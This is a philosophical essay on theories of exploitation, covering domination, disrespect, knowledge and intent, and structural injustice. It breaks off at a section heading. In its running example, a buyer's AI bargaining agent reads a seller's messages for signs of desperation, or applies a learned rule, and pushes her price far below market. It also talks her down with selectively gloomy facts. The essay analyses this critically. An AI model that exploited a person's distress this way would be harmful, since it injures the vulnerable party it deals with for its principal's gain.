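Ant could shelter Grasshopper at no loss to himself. Vrousalis argues that, whether or not Ant has to help, giving Grasshopper a sweatshop contract is morally worse than sheltering him for free, because the contract exploits him. Yet Grasshopper is poor through his own choices, so many egalitarians would see no injustice in the inequality between them. Vrousalis concludes that exploitation doesn't require an unjust distribution of wealth, and that it isn't the same as taking unfair advantage.

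Vrousalis then changes the example so that free shelter is worth only 2 to Grasshopper. The contract now leaves Grasshopper as well off as free shelter would, and Ant better off, but Vrousalis still thinks it would be wrong to choose the contract. The intuition seems much weaker here, because Grasshopper has no reason to prefer the free shelter.

On Vrousalis's view, Ant wrongs Grasshopper by dominating him. One person dominates another when he takes advantage of his power over her in a disrespectful way, which offends against people's equal status. Vrousalis's test of respect is whether the parties could tell each other the reasons for an action without shame or guilt. Ant could hardly say to Grasshopper, "I asked for your labour because you would have frozen otherwise." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Vrousalis describes domination in a 2021 article as getting someone to treat your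 power over her as a reason to do what you want. It becomes exploitation when the aim is to enrich yourself. His later book is meant to move the debate away from "harm, coercion, or unfairness", according to The Anarchist Library's *What is the relationship between domination and exploitation?*.

But the argument about Grasshopper depends on what unfairness means. Vrousalis takes fairness to be equality adjusted for people's own choices. Wertheimer's fair market value doesn't adjust for those choices, so on his account the sweatshop contract could be unfair no matter how Grasshopper came to need shelter. The example is good evidence that exploitation doesn't require an unjust background, but it doesn't show that exploitation can occur on fair terms.

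The philosopher Richard Arneson argues that people often profit from one another's weaknesses without dividing the gains unfairly or doing anything wrong. In the encyclopedia's example, a man who sells a sandwich to a hungry woman profits from her hunger, but if he charges an ordinary price, it is hard to see what he has done wrong.

Vrousalis might answer that she could buy a sandwich elsewhere, so this seller has no power over her. But he can't easily rely on this reply, because he thinks employers dominate workers even in a perfectly competitive labour market. To explain how, he imagines three thugs who are each too weak to rob a man alone. One of them gets the man's wallet by threatening him with all three, and so dominates him with a power they hold only as a group. If employers can dominate workers through their collective control of jobs, it seems sandwich sellers could dominate hungry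 people through their collective control of sandwiches.

Vrousalis needs to rely on disrespect instead. The sandwich seller can explain his price without embarrassment, whereas a rescuer who demands a million euros cannot. This gives the right answers in both cases, but Arneson can say that the rescuer should be embarrassed because the price is unfair. Vrousalis (2016) replies that Arneson's view misses some genuine cases of exploitation and reduces the concept to mere unfairness. He also distinguishes domination from simply using someone's vulnerability, which he takes to be Wood's account. The sandwich case refutes the simple claim that it is wrong to profit from another person's need. It also refutes Vrousalis's account unless he can explain why an offer is disrespectful without mentioning its terms.

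### When she needs the car for work

The situation of the woman selling her car by Friday meets Goodin's conditions. She needs cash much more than the buyer needs a car, only he can pay in time, and he is free to walk away. Goodin would therefore object to the buyer's agent using her deadline to bring the price down to $3,100 below the market.

Valdman's account also requires that she could not reasonably refuse, which is less clear. She probably could not if missing the rent would mean eviction, but she could if it would mean a small late fee and an awkward conversation with the landlord. The deadline reduced the least she would accept by $3,400, though, so either she expects something much worse than a late fee or she is panicking.

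On Snyder's account, she has little to complain about. Even $4,000, the least she would accept, would cover the rent twice over, so her basic needs don't require the buyer to pay more.

The buyer uses the seller's vulnerability to enrich himself, which is the core of Vrousalis's definition. But the definition also requires a systematic relationship, and these two are strangers making a single sale. Vrousalis probably can't insist on that requirement, because the rescuer and the person in the pit in his example may be strangers too. His definition of economic exploitation also requires the exploiter to take the fruits of someone's labour, and Vrousalis (2019) measures exploitation in labour time. One could convert the seller's loss into hours of work, so that $3,100 is 155 hours' pay if she earns $20 an hour, but this is a rather forced way to describe what is wrong with the sale.

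Now suppose she can only get to work by car, and the cheapest reliable replacement costs $5,000. The car is now worth more to her, so the least she would accept should rise, say from $4,000 to $4,400. She still accepts $4,500, but gains only $100 compared with no deal. After paying the rent, she can't afford another car, and she loses her job.

Snyder's account now seems to require a higher price of $6,800, because the seller needs that much to pay the rent and replace the car. That is still $800 below the market price, and the buyer would have paid up to $7,800. If a replacement cost $6,500, she would need $8,300, which is more than her car is worth to him. He might also deny that he is responsible for keeping her in work, since she relies on him only for this month's rent. An employer would find it harder to deny that responsibility.

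For Goodin and Vrousalis, the new fact makes the wrong more serious but doesn't change what kind of wrong it is, because the buyer's power still comes from the seller's deadline. The effect is more complicated on Valdman's account, because refusing would now save her job. But if refusing also means eviction, it may still be more than anyone could reasonably expect of her.

### Outmatched but not in need

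Suppose instead that she has no deadline, no money troubles and plenty of other possible buyers, but the buyer's agent is a much better negotiator than she is. The lowest price she would accept is $7,400, which is $200 below the market price. If she keeps to that minimum, the agent can get a lower price only by changing what she is willing to accept. It might do this by selecting true but gloomy facts about the used-car market, so that she sells for $5,500.

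Her basic needs are not at stake, so Snyder's account provides no objection. Goodin's conditions aren't met either, because she doesn't need this buyer's money. The agent doesn't steal anything, so the case also differs from Goodin's example of stealing from people by taking advantage of their honesty or blindness, even if being a poor negotiator might seem a little like being blind. Goodin's more general description of exploitation, "playing for advantage in situations where it is inappropriate to do so", could better support an objection. One could argue that it is inappropriate to bargain hard against someone who has no chance of holding her own, though the argument would have to explain why a difference in skill matters in bargaining and not in chess.

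On Valdman's account, she could reasonably have said no. His wording also covers people who cannot refuse at all, and a persuasive enough negotiator might conceivably bring someone to that point. Ordinary persuasion doesn't. (Courts that ask whether someone was at a "special disadvantage" have to draw a similar line.)

Vrousalis's 2013 account is the most favourable to the woman who sells for $5,500. He counts gullibility and ignorance as vulnerabilities, though not economic ones, and warns that differences in knowledge and talent could support domination even after differences in wealth had gone. But his 2021 definition requires the weaker party to act because of the other side's power over her. The woman with the deadline meets this condition. She takes $4,500 because she knows the buyer can walk away and nobody else can pay in time. The woman who sells for $5,500 thinks she got a reasonable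 price and doesn't realise that the agent had any power over her. By this definition the buyer hasn't dominated her, and he could avoid the charge by using an agent whose influence she doesn't notice.

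## Degradation and treating people as mere means

A woman who sells her car too cheaply can complain about the price, about how few alternatives she had, or about being used by the buyer. Some philosophers think the last complaint is central. On their view, exploitation wrongs people by failing to respect their value, and a low price is at most a sign of that failure.

### Treating a weakness as an opportunity

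According to Wood, exploiting a person means using them or their capacities by taking advantage of a vulnerability. He holds that most of us think it shameful to exploit others and degrading to be exploited. Proper respect for others rules out treating their weaknesses as opportunities to advance our own interests.

Wood distinguishes the weakness an exploiter takes advantage of from what he gets to use as a result. The patriot who blackmails a collaborating official takes advantage of the official's scandalous secret and gets to use his government position. In the car sale, the agent takes advantage of the rent deadline, and the buyer gets a cheap car.

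The exploited weakness can be something other than a need. Wood discusses a film in which con men swindle a powerful criminal by playing on his greed, arrogance and vengefulness. He thinks they still do the man an evil, though poetic justice more than makes up for it. So his account can cover the woman with no deadline who sells her car for $5,500 because the buyer's agent talks her down. She needs nothing from the buyer, but she is easy to persuade.

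A sandwich seller also makes use of his customers' hunger, so it is difficult to say when using a vulnerability is wrong. Wood (2016), in *Unjust Exploitation*, says that using one for one's own ends is sometimes wrong even when it is not unjust. His notes to the earlier article suggest what bothers him. He cites a passage in which the young Marx contrasts people who see one another's needs only as sources of dependence and power with people who see those needs as a chance to affirm their common humanity. Wood admires the contrast but rejects the claim that every market exchange exploits someone.

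Perhaps, then, a decent shopkeeper differs in that he wants to make money and also cares whether his customers eat. But that difference is in his thoughts, and a customer who pays the same price either way might reasonably not care about it.

### Sample's three kinds of disrespect

Sample's 2003 book gives more definite conditions, defining exploitation as dealing with someone for the sake of advantage in a way that degrades her or fails to respect her inherent value. Sample aims partly to improve on Goodin, who bases the duty to protect vulnerable people on consequences. She objects that if only consequences matter, it is hard to condemn a deal that leaves both sides better off. If the wrong is a lack of respect, one person can degrade another even while improving her situation. A defender of Goodin could reply that how a benefit comes about matters as well as its size.

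According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sample identifies three ways we can fail to respect someone. We can neglect what they need for their wellbeing, take advantage of an injustice done to them, or treat some aspect of them as a market commodity when it ought not to be one.

Following Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, Sample understands basic needs as capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do and be. She requires us to take account of someone's needs when we choose to deal with them for our own advantage, not to meet everyone's needs. She makes an exception when no mutually beneficial deal could meet the weaker party's needs. Even so, the condition seems too broad. A woman who buys a handmade wallet at a craft fair probably gives no thought to whether the maker can afford a dentist, and it would be harsh to say that she degrades him. The condition is more plausible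 if it applies only when the other person is obviously destitute.

Sample thinks injustice leads to exploitation only when it has seriously weakened someone's bargaining position. This excludes trivial cases, but perhaps not the case of a lawyer who is unjustly dismissed and takes a badly paid teaching job. Yet if the college pays him what it pays everyone else, it is hard to see how it disrespects him.

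Her third category, improper commodification, is the most controversial. She suggests that it includes the sale of sex, but she doesn't defend a list of things that should not be for sale. She later accepts that improper commodification is not exploitation by itself, but typically results from some earlier vulnerability. One could say the same about child labour, since on one view the wrong lies in the poverty that makes parents send their children to work rather than in the existence of a market. If so, only her other two categories remain, neglected needs and injustice, and other theories of exploitation already appeal to both.

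Sample also thinks people can exploit others by mistake. An employer may wrongly believe his workers deserve no respect, or he may believe they deserve it but misjudge what it requires. So the disrespect she means need not involve contempt.

### Two readings of Kant's formula

Sample takes her idea of respect from Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, as do Denis Arnold and Norman Bowie in their work on sweatshops. In *What We Could Rationally Will*, Parfit (2002) states Kant's Formula of Humanity as the requirement that we treat rational beings "never merely as a means, but always as ends-in-themselves". The word "merely" is important because using someone as a means can be permissible, as when a climber stands on her partner's shoulders.

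One explanation of the difference appeals to consent. The philosophers Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard think we use people merely as means when we act in ways they could not consent to. Kant's own example is a lying promise. If a man borrows money he secretly intends to keep, the lender can't agree to what he is really doing, because the plan would fail if she knew about it. Coercion fails the same test because it takes away the victim's choice. Korsgaard holds that someone can consent only if she knows what is going on and has some power over it.

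O'Neill's reading of Kant explains why fraud and coercion are wrong, but the driver in the snow bank knows what the $200 is for and can refuse the offer, as can the woman who accepts $4,500 to make her rent. Wood points out that people can and do consent to exploitation, so if O'Neill is right about what Kant meant, Kant's principle is weaker than the belief that makes most of us object to exploitation. He suggests that treating people as ends may require much more than O'Neill's reading does, including not taking advantage of their vulnerabilities in many situations even when they would consent.

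The woman who sells for $5,500 has a better case under the consent reading. The agent picked out gloomy facts to lower her expectations, and this might not have worked if it had told her what it was doing. But people who haggle usually expect the other side to be selective, and she may have accepted that when she started. If she didn't, then under the consent reading the agent's treatment of her was wrong, while its treatment of the woman who was desperate for cash was permissible.

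Another question is what makes consent impossible. The philosopher Samuel Kerstein imagines hailing a taxi without knowing that the driver is under hypnosis and believes he can't turn down any request. The driver can't refuse, but Kerstein doesn't seem to use him merely as a means. A defender of O'Neill can reply that her test concerns the passenger's way of acting, which would have left an ordinary driver free to refuse.

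According to *Never Merely as a Means* (2023), Kant scholars have based criteria for treating people merely as means on possible, actual and rational consent. Parfit objects to the view that we must not treat people in ways to which they cannot consent. Suppose you ask me whether Grey committed a murder. If I tell you the truth, you won't be able to hide your knowledge from Grey, and he will kill you. I should lie to you, even though asking for your consent would defeat the lie. Parfit proposes instead that we must not treat people in ways to which they could not rationally consent if they knew the relevant facts.

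Whether the seller could rationally consent to selling the car for $4,500 depends on which alternatives we count, which is the problem of the baseline again. If the only alternative is no sale, she could rationally agree, since she gains $500. But the buyer could also pay $7,600. If she could choose between these prices, she would have little reason to choose the lower one, which would cost her $3,100 and benefit him by no more than that.

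Parfit thinks that whether we treat someone merely as a means depends on our attitudes and policies, and partly on what we would have done if the facts had been different. His mother met bandits while travelling on a Chinese river in the 1930s. Their principles allowed them to take only half of anyone's property, so they let her choose whether to give up her engagement ring or her wedding ring. Parfit says that even if they acted wrongly, they did not treat her merely as a means, because a moral belief limited what they would do to her.

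Parfit then describes a gangster who regards a coffee seller as he would a vending machine. The gangster would rob the seller if it were worth the trouble, but it isn't, so he pays for his coffee. He treats the seller merely as a means. Parfit concludes that the gangster's attitude is bad and his act has no moral worth, but that none of this makes it wrong for him to buy the coffee.

These two cases are hard to explain if exploitation depends on the exploiter's attitude. Suppose the car buyer could have paid $4,001 but pays $4,500 because he thinks going that low would be indecent. His scruple costs him $499, so he doesn't treat the seller merely as a means, but he may still have exploited her. If the gangster had bought the car for $7,600 because he couldn't be bothered to haggle, he would not have exploited her, even though he would have felt nothing for her.

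Parfit also rejects limiting the principle to people who harm someone without her consent while treating her merely as a means. If the gangster can save his child's life only by bruising a stranger's leg, he may do so, even though he sees the stranger as a mere tool. The limited principle also would not cover the car sale, because the seller consented and was harmed only by comparison with a fair price.

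### Does disrespect reduce to unfairness?

The British political philosopher Jonathan Wolff reached a similar conclusion in 1999. He starts from the idea that to exploit someone is to use her circumstances in a way that fails to acknowledge her as an end in herself, then asks how different moral traditions would interpret this. He concludes that, on a Kantian interpretation, exploiters use someone's vulnerable circumstances to get her to comply with an arrangement that violates norms of fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, his Aristotelian and utilitarian interpretations also lead back to fairness.

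The encyclopedia draws the same conclusion about Sample, since neglecting needs and profiting from injustice are both ways of dealing unfairly. On this view, disrespect may explain what is wrong with the unfairness but does not help determine which deals are exploitative. Gilabert's account in *Exploitation, Solidarity, and Dignity* seems open to the same objection. He says exploiters use their greater power to get other people to benefit them more than they ought to, and we need a standard for how much that is.

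Cases that vary the buyer's manners and the price separately support the objection. A buyer who sneers at the woman and pays $7,600 is rude to her, but it would be odd to call him an exploiter. A buyer who is kind and apologetic but pays $4,500 still seems to be exploiting her. The survey about mug sales, in which disrespect mattered little, also supports the objection.

Wood would disagree, because he thinks exploitation can be degrading without being unfair. But the patriot uses blackmail and the con men use fraud, so these examples are weak evidence about deals that people make freely and knowingly.

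A more modest defence is that respect explains why an unfair deal wrongs someone. If a computer error had set the price at $4,500, the seller would have lost the same $3,100, and she could ask for it back. If a buyer instead notices her trouble and uses it, she may feel that he owes her an apology as well as the money. This defence seems right, and it is compatible with Wolff's conclusion. But it means that a theory of degradation also needs a theory of fair terms, and so must address the disputes about market prices and equal splits.

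### A bargainer without attitudes

The buyer's AI agent detected the seller's trouble and used it, but it may have had no attitude towards her. If it had none, does the complaint that someone used her still hold?

One could answer that no degradation took place. Rain can ruin a farmer without insulting him, and if degradation requires a contemptuous or indifferent mind, mindless software can't degrade anyone. This fits Parfit's emphasis on attitudes, but his account also refers to policies, which a software agent can have. This agent might have offered $4,001 if it had predicted that she would accept. It might also follow a rule against lying, even when a lie would get a better price. That looks a little like the bandits' rule about taking half, but the bandits held back because they believed that taking more would be wrong, and an agent could follow its rule without any such belief.

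Even if the agent can't treat her merely as a means, this doesn't show that the sale was acceptable. Parfit's gangster has a terrible attitude but does nothing wrong, so whether an act is wrong can be independent of the agent's attitude. A low price could likewise be wrong without a bad attitude behind it.

Another answer is that the disrespect belongs to the people who deployed the system. This is convincing if the buyer told his agent to find out how desperate each seller was and pay as little as possible. He would be no more respectful for having left the reading to a machine. But he may have asked only for "a good price", expected to pay about $7,000, and been embarrassed when he saw the result. He never knew about the rent, so he can't have regarded it as an opportunity. Sample's account still allows a charge of disrespect, since he may have misjudged what respect required when he handed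 over the bargaining without setting any limits. That is closer to carelessness than to using someone. (How responsibility divides between the buyer and the agent's developer is a further question.)

The remaining possibility is that the treatment itself expresses disrespect, whoever carries it out. Parfit quotes Wood's interpretation of Kant, on which the Formula of Humanity requires that our actions "express proper respect or reverence for the worth of humanity". An action can express disrespect that nobody involved feels. A sign that bars an ethnic group from a restaurant is insulting even if the waiter who hangs it disagrees with it and the owner only wants to please his customers. Similarly, a procedure that searches a woman's messages for signs of desperation and lowers the offer when it finds them treats her trouble as an opportunity, even if no one thinks of it that way.

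This handles Parfit's cases better than an account based on attitudes. The gangster's payment is an ordinary purchase, whatever he thinks of the coffee seller, and taking half of a traveller's property is an insult, however scrupulous the bandits are. It also fits one half of Wood's description of exploitation. Shameful treatment might degrade the person who receives it even if nobody involved is capable of feeling ashamed.

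But we still have to say what a given treatment expresses. If the agent had found out about the deadline and then offered $7,600 with payment by Thursday, its use of her messages would have looked considerate. The low offer made that use insulting, which suggests that Wolff is right and that the insult depends largely on unfairness.

But the unfair price may not explain all of the wrong. Suppose a second agent never reads sellers' messages and offers $4,500 for every car worth $7,600. The woman accepts and ends up as badly off as she did with the first agent. On a fair-price account, her complaint is the same in both cases. If degradation consists in singling out her weakness and using it, only the agent that read her messages degraded her. This contrast may not hold, though, if the buyer chose the second agent because he knows that only desperate people accept such offers.

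## Whether exploiting someone requires knowledge or intent

An agent offers $4,500 for every car worth $7,600 and never finds out that one of the sellers has rent due on Friday. Whether anyone exploits her depends partly on whether people can exploit others without realising it. They can on a purely distributive account, on which only the division of gains between the parties matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a possible example. Many American women once became schoolteachers because professions such as law and medicine shut them out. Society gained well-qualified teachers as a result, and this may have been exploitation even if nobody intended it.

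Ferguson (2020), in *Are we all exploiters?*, argues that purely distributive accounts prove too much, because they imply that nearly every deal is exploitative.

### The bus fare

Ferguson first argues that most deals are somewhat unfair. He takes the bus to work most mornings, and a return ticket costs, say, $5. The ride is worth more to him when it is raining or he has a class to teach, but the fare stays the same. To use invented figures, suppose that carrying him costs the company $1. On a rainy day when he teaches, he would pay up to $15, so an equal split of the surplus would put the fare at $8, and he pays $3 too little. On a fine day with nothing urgent to do, he would pay at most $6, so an equal split would put the fare at $3.50, and he pays $1.50 too much.

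The same problem affects accounts that define a fair price as the price in a just market. The philosopher Steven Walt pointed out in 1984 that most of what people own has a violation of rights somewhere in its history. If past injustice affects today's prices, most of those prices are unfair to somebody.

If wrongful exploitation is just unfair dealing, then almost every deal is wrongful exploitation. Ferguson sees two problems with this. The first, the scope problem, is that there is little point in singling out sweatshops and price gouging if buying breakfast is exploitation too. Some wrongs are common, though. Peter Singer argues that wealthy people in general do too little for the poor, and the number of people he accuses doesn't count against his argument. But we know roughly who the wealthy are, whereas the passenger and the bus company have good reason to think that one of them gains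 unfairly and no idea which. The second, the blame problem, is that we ordinarily think exploiters deserve blame, but it would be inappropriate to blame either the passenger or the company.

The argument works better against an equal split than against Wertheimer's fair market value. A competitive fare doesn't change when one passenger has a class to teach, so a company that charges everyone about that much treats nobody unfairly. Ferguson avoids this problem by reading Wertheimer's benchmark as the price in a just market, which is more than Wertheimer claimed for it. Someone who favours an equal split could also allow some leeway, as Aquinas did with the just price.

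Leeway doesn't help when a large unfair gain is accidental. Suppose a woman sells an old violin at a yard sale for $50, and neither she nor the buyer has any idea it is worth $20,000. He gains a lot at her expense, but it would be strange to say he exploited her. This case seems a better argument than the bus fare for thinking that exploitation requires some kind of awareness.

Vrousalis instead defines exploitation as domination, without requiring unfairness. Ferguson tests this definition by changing the price in Vrousalis's rescue case, in which a man finds a woman in a pit. If the man asks a fair price for getting her out, it is hard to see how he exploits her. So Ferguson keeps the unfairness condition and adds one about the exploiter's state of mind.

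### How much an exploiter has to know

Ferguson argues that a stronger party can exploit someone without intending to gain unfairly. Ferguson's example is a businessman who opens a shop in a region because he needs a presence there. He foresees that local conditions will let him pay his few employees an unfair wage, and although he didn't come to save on wages, he is still to blame for underpaying them.

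Requiring knowledge is also too strong, because knowing something usually takes a good reason for believing it, and someone can have a bad reason for correctly believing that a price is unfair. In Ferguson's example, a shopkeeper who thinks it is unfair to charge odd-numbered prices on Tuesdays sells an apple for $151 on a Tuesday. He correctly believes that the price is unfair, so he seems blameworthy even though he doesn't strictly know it. The example is slightly awkward because he would have thought $150 was fair. A cleaner example would be a landlord who correctly believes that he overcharges his tenant, but only because a fortune-teller told him so.

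On Ferguson's revised view, an exploiter need not believe that the deal is unfair. He must only believe that his gains from it wrong the other party, and be aware of this at the time. Ferguson imagines a man who thinks that exploitation is a matter of domination and has nothing to do with unfairness. The man believes that he dominates a woman and that dealing with her will exploit her, but he mistakenly believes that the terms are fair. It would be odd if his philosophical mistake meant that he did not exploit her.

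Even this condition leaves out some of the worst exploiters. Some slaveholders believed in a natural hierarchy of races, and so may not have thought that they wronged anyone. Ferguson's answer is that they were to blame for not realising it. On his final account, the stronger party exploits the weaker one if and only if:

1. he gains unfairly from her, and
2. either he believes that his gains wrong her, or he is unaware of this and is to blame for being unaware.

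He compares these conditions to the guilty act and the guilty mind in criminal law, and treats each as a wrong in its own right. He thinks negligence is arguably less bad than acting knowingly.

Suppose that a slaveholder has doubts, studies the question, and finds only books that support his prejudice. Ferguson accepts that this man does not exploit his slaves if he really is not to blame for his ignorance. Ferguson adds that such people must have been extremely rare, and that slavery wrongs people in other ways too. His conclusion is still hard to accept, because the man lived off labour to which he had no right, and whether he exploited the people who did it should not depend on which books he found.

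Steiner (2017), in *Exploitation, Intentionality and Injustice*, argues that because exploitation is a form of injustice, people can exploit someone without intending to. Suppose a pickpocket robs a man on his way to a car auction. The man has to stop bidding, and a rival who knows nothing of the theft gets the car cheaply. On Steiner's theory, the rival exploits the seller, who would have received more if nobody had violated the first bidder's rights. This need not imply that the rival deserves blame. Someone who unknowingly buys a stolen bicycle may also be blameless, though the owner can still ask for it back.

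The disagreement is partly about whether exploitation is more like lying or more like breaking a promise. People can break a promise by accident, and we excuse them when they do, but nobody lies by accident. The example of the violin buyer suggests that exploitation is like lying, and the example of the slaveholder suggests that it is like breaking a promise. The disagreement matters less than it might seem, because Ferguson agrees that an unfair gain is wrong whatever the recipient believes. His second condition is convincing as an account of when exploiters deserve blame, but less convincing as an account of what the other party can complain about.

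Ferguson has since argued that unfairness is not the primary wrong of exploitation either, because valid consent to a deal overrides its unfairness. If so, a buyer who knows his price is unfair might still not wrong a seller who validly agreed to it.

### Knowing, intending and not wanting to know

When people say that a buyer knew what he was doing, they could mean that he knew the seller was in trouble, knew the price was unfair, set out to take advantage of her trouble, or deliberately avoided finding out about it.

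A surgeon may know that her patient is desperate and still charge the usual fee. A man at a house clearance may know that he is paying a tenth of what a desk is worth, but not that the family needs money. A locksmith who advertises to people who have lost their keys intends to profit from their trouble, but may charge them a fair price. The businessman who opened his shop for strategic reasons knows that his employees have few options and that their wage is unfair, but he didn't set out to use their weakness.

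Of these, Ferguson's belief condition is closest to knowing that the terms are unfair. Knowing about the other person's trouble matters mainly as evidence of that unfairness. Once the car buyer hears about the rent, he can no longer tell himself that she is selling cheaply because she no longer likes the colour.

He might therefore tell his agent never to report why anyone is selling. Ferguson thinks that most people who keep themselves ignorant to avoid the belief condition will satisfy the negligence condition instead. That seems right, but "negligence" may be too mild a word. Someone who gives that instruction probably suspects what he would hear, which makes him more like a person who knows than one who never thought about it. (The law has its own rules about what a stronger party must have known.)

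Choosing not to find out isn't always suspicious, though. An agent that pays every seller $7,600 protects them by ignoring their circumstances. The instruction not to find out looks bad when the buyer also pays prices he would struggle to justify if he knew the sellers' reasons.

### Four ways to arrive at $4,500

Suppose the woman with the rent deadline sells her car for $4,500 in each of these versions of the sale:

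- The buyer hears about her rent from a friend and tells his agent.
- The agent infers the deadline from her messages, and the buyer knows nothing about it.
- The agent follows a rule that it learned from thousands of past sales in which the aim was to pay as little as possible. It makes lower offers to people who reply within a minute and ask twice about the payment date, but nothing in it represents a deadline or a need for money.
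- The agent offers $4,500 to everyone who has a car like hers.

A fair-price account treats all four alike because the price is the same. Steiner's theory also treats them alike, but its verdict depends on whether an earlier injustice lowered the price she could get. On Ferguson's account, exploitation requires someone who believed, or should have believed, that the gain wronged her.

When the buyer passes on what his friend told him, he is the obvious person to call the exploiter, because he knows about the rent and can see the price. But suppose he sincerely thinks that any price two adults agree on is fair. Then he doesn't believe that he wrongs her, and he exploits her only if he is to blame for his opinion. If he formed it by carefully reading philosophers who defend the non-worseness claim, he has looked into the question more thoroughly than most people, which makes his case uncomfortably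 similar to that of the slaveholder who studied books defending slavery.

When the agent infers the deadline, we also have to ask whether software can believe anything. Ferguson's account needs only part of an answer. If believing that she has a deadline just means holding that information and acting on it, the agent believes it. But the belief that matters is that the gain wrongs her, and an agent can work out a deadline without forming any view about that. A language model might say, if someone asked, that $4,500 was unfair to her. This wouldn't be enough if the thought played no part in the bargaining, because Ferguson requires awareness at the time. With a person, we would go on to ask whether he should have thought of it, but it is unclear what it would mean to blame software for failing to. So unless the agent registered that it was wronging her and carried on, any exploiter has to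 be a human being. The buyer may qualify if he had reason to expect his agent to bargain like this. (Whether he also counts as knowing what his agent knows is a separate question.)

With the learned rule, nobody knows about the deadline, and even the agent has no information about it as such. But the low price depends on her rent being due. If it had not been, she would have replied more slowly, and the agent would have offered her more. This is targeting, or offering people worse terms because of a weakness. We can test for it by asking whether the offer would change if she lacked the weakness but the car were the same. The flat offer of $4,500 would not change, so the buyer who makes it takes advantage of her blindly.

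John Locke drew a similar line, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He thought a merchant could justly sell corn at the high going rate in a town close to famine, as long as people there could afford it. But he thought it unjust to charge a captain 5,000 pounds for an anchor that usually sells for 100 just because his ship is in distress and he has no choice. The anchor's seller knows about the captain's distress, whereas the learned rule can single people out in the same way without anyone knowing about theirs. If it is degrading to have one's weakness singled out, the rule seems to degrade the woman as much as the agent that read her messages did.

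A dealer who uses such a rule to buy 500 cars a month can check whether it targets anyone by looking at which sellers get the lowest offers and asking why. His ignorance becomes harder to excuse the longer he doesn't look. Someone buying a single car has no records to check. On Ferguson's account, the dealer could be an exploiter and the private buyer innocent, even though they used the same software and the women who sold to them lost the same amount.

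The buyer who makes the flat offer knows that he is paying $3,100 below the market price, while the bus company can't tell whether it or the passenger gains unfairly. This makes the flat offer less innocent than the bus fare it resembles, though it might seem the most innocent of the four. Owners who are in no hurry want about $7,400, so if he makes the offer to 100 people and three accept, he can infer that those three are probably in some kind of trouble. If he keeps making the offer after that, he is, on Ferguson's account, at least negligent.

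## Unjust starting points and structural exploitation

The woman selling her car was short of $1,800 before the buyer or his agent had heard of her. Some philosophers look for the wrong of exploitation in how people came to have what they bring to a bargain. On their view, whether she should have been short of money at all matters more than what the buyer knew.

Marx thought that workers who own no land or machines must sell their labour or starve, and that their wages therefore cover little more than the cost of staying alive. Suppose a worker produces enough value in the first six hours of a twelve-hour day to cover his wage. The value he produces in the other six hours, which Marx called surplus value, goes to his employer, just as the product of a serf's unpaid days went to his lord. Marx measured exploitation by the ratio of surplus value to wages, which here is 100%. This calculation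 assumes that labour is the source of all economic value, an idea that economists largely abandoned after the 1870s and most philosophers have also dropped. That idea can't explain why untouched land is valuable, and like Andrews's standard of equal labour, it provides no good way to compare skilled work with easy work. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff added that the choice of labour is arbitrary, because one could build a formally identical theory in which corn creates all the value.

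Cohen tried to keep Marx's charge of exploitation without Marx's theory of value. Even if workers don't create value, he argued, they make the things that have value, and capitalists take some of that value. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, governments also take part of what workers make, through taxes that support children and the infirm, and few people call that exploitation. Whether the taking is wrong seems to depend on who is entitled to what, so it may be better to start with the distribution of property.

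### Roemer's withdrawal test

In 1982 Roemer replaced Marx's labour accounting with a question about what would happen if people left. Divide a society into one group and everyone else. The rest of society exploits the group if:

1. the group would be better off withdrawing with its fair share of the society's assets, and
2. the rest would then be worse off than they are now.

For capitalist exploitation, a fair share is an equal share per person of all transferable property. Suppose 100 people live on an island, where 10 own all the land and do no work. The other 90 grow 13 tonnes of grain each, keep 8 and hand over 5, so each owner gets 45. If the workers left with nine-tenths of the land, they might grow only 12 tonnes each on their slightly smaller plots, but they would keep it all. The owners would have to farm the remaining tenth themselves and would get about 12 tonnes each. The owners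 therefore exploit the workers, because the workers would be better off with their fair share of the land and the owners would be worse off with theirs.

Roemer later added that, for a group to be exploited, the rest of society must also be worse off if the group left with the property it has now. Otherwise, the people of a rich island could count as exploiting those of a poor island they had never heard of.

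Roemer defines other kinds of exploitation by changing what the group may take with it when it leaves. Feudal serfs would have been better off leaving with only what they already had, assuming their lords' protection was worthless. In the version Roemer calls socialist exploitation, people also take an equal share of everyone's skills and talents. Nobody could actually do this, but imagining it lets us ask whether talented people exploit others in a society that has already shared out its property. The test doesn't determine which of these shares is fair, so someone who thinks the ten owners are entitled to their land can accept Roemer's reasoning and still deny that the owners exploit anyone.

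Jon Elster, a political theorist, found a stranger problem with Roemer's test. He imagined two groups of equal size, with equal assets, that never trade with each other. One group follows a puritan religion and works long hours, but it can keep this up only while it can see the other, lazy group, which it smugly expects to suffer for ever. The lazy group works little because it wrongly blames long hours for the puritans' grim way of life. If the lazy group left with its half of the assets, it would no longer see the puritans, so it would work more and be better off. The puritans would lose their motive to work and be worse off. By Roemer's test the puritans exploit the lazy group, though they take nothing from it. Roemer's later addition to the test doesn't help, because the puritans would also lose their motive if they were the ones to leave.

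To exclude such cases, Roemer required that the exploiting group also dominate the other. The philosopher Will Kymlicka calls this requirement ad hoc, since Roemer's moral objection was to the distribution of productive assets, which has no connection with dominance. Roemer admitted that he had no clear account of dominance. Veneziani (2008), in *Exploitation, inequality, and power*, still describes Roemer's theory as making no reference to power or dominance, which suggests that the condition never became an integral part of it. It might have been simpler to require that goods or labour pass from one group to the other.

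### Steiner's test

Unlike Roemer's test, which applies to whole groups, we can use Steiner's to judge whether a particular buyer exploits a particular seller. According to Steiner, a stronger party exploits a weaker one when he gains more from their deal, and she gains less, than they would have if an earlier injustice had not occurred. A third party may have committed the injustice, as in Steiner's example of the pickpocket at the car auction.

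The Stanford Encyclopedia applies this to a worker who earns $2 an hour. If she earns so little because someone unjustly deprived her of other jobs, her employer exploits her. He doesn't exploit her if she earns so little just because she has few skills that anyone wants, even if he could easily pay more and she can't live on her wage.

Suppose the car seller can't pay her rent because her last employer withheld $1,800 in wages. If she had been paid, she would have accepted no less than $7,400 for the car. A buyer who gets it for $4,500 gains from that injustice at her expense, so he exploits her. He doesn't exploit her if she lost the $1,800 betting on a horse. The buyer's agent might read the same messages and pay the same $4,500 in both cases. It could ask her why she needs the money, but if her answer affected the price, she would have an incentive to blame her employer whether or not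 he had withheld her wages.

### Is an earlier injustice necessary, or enough?

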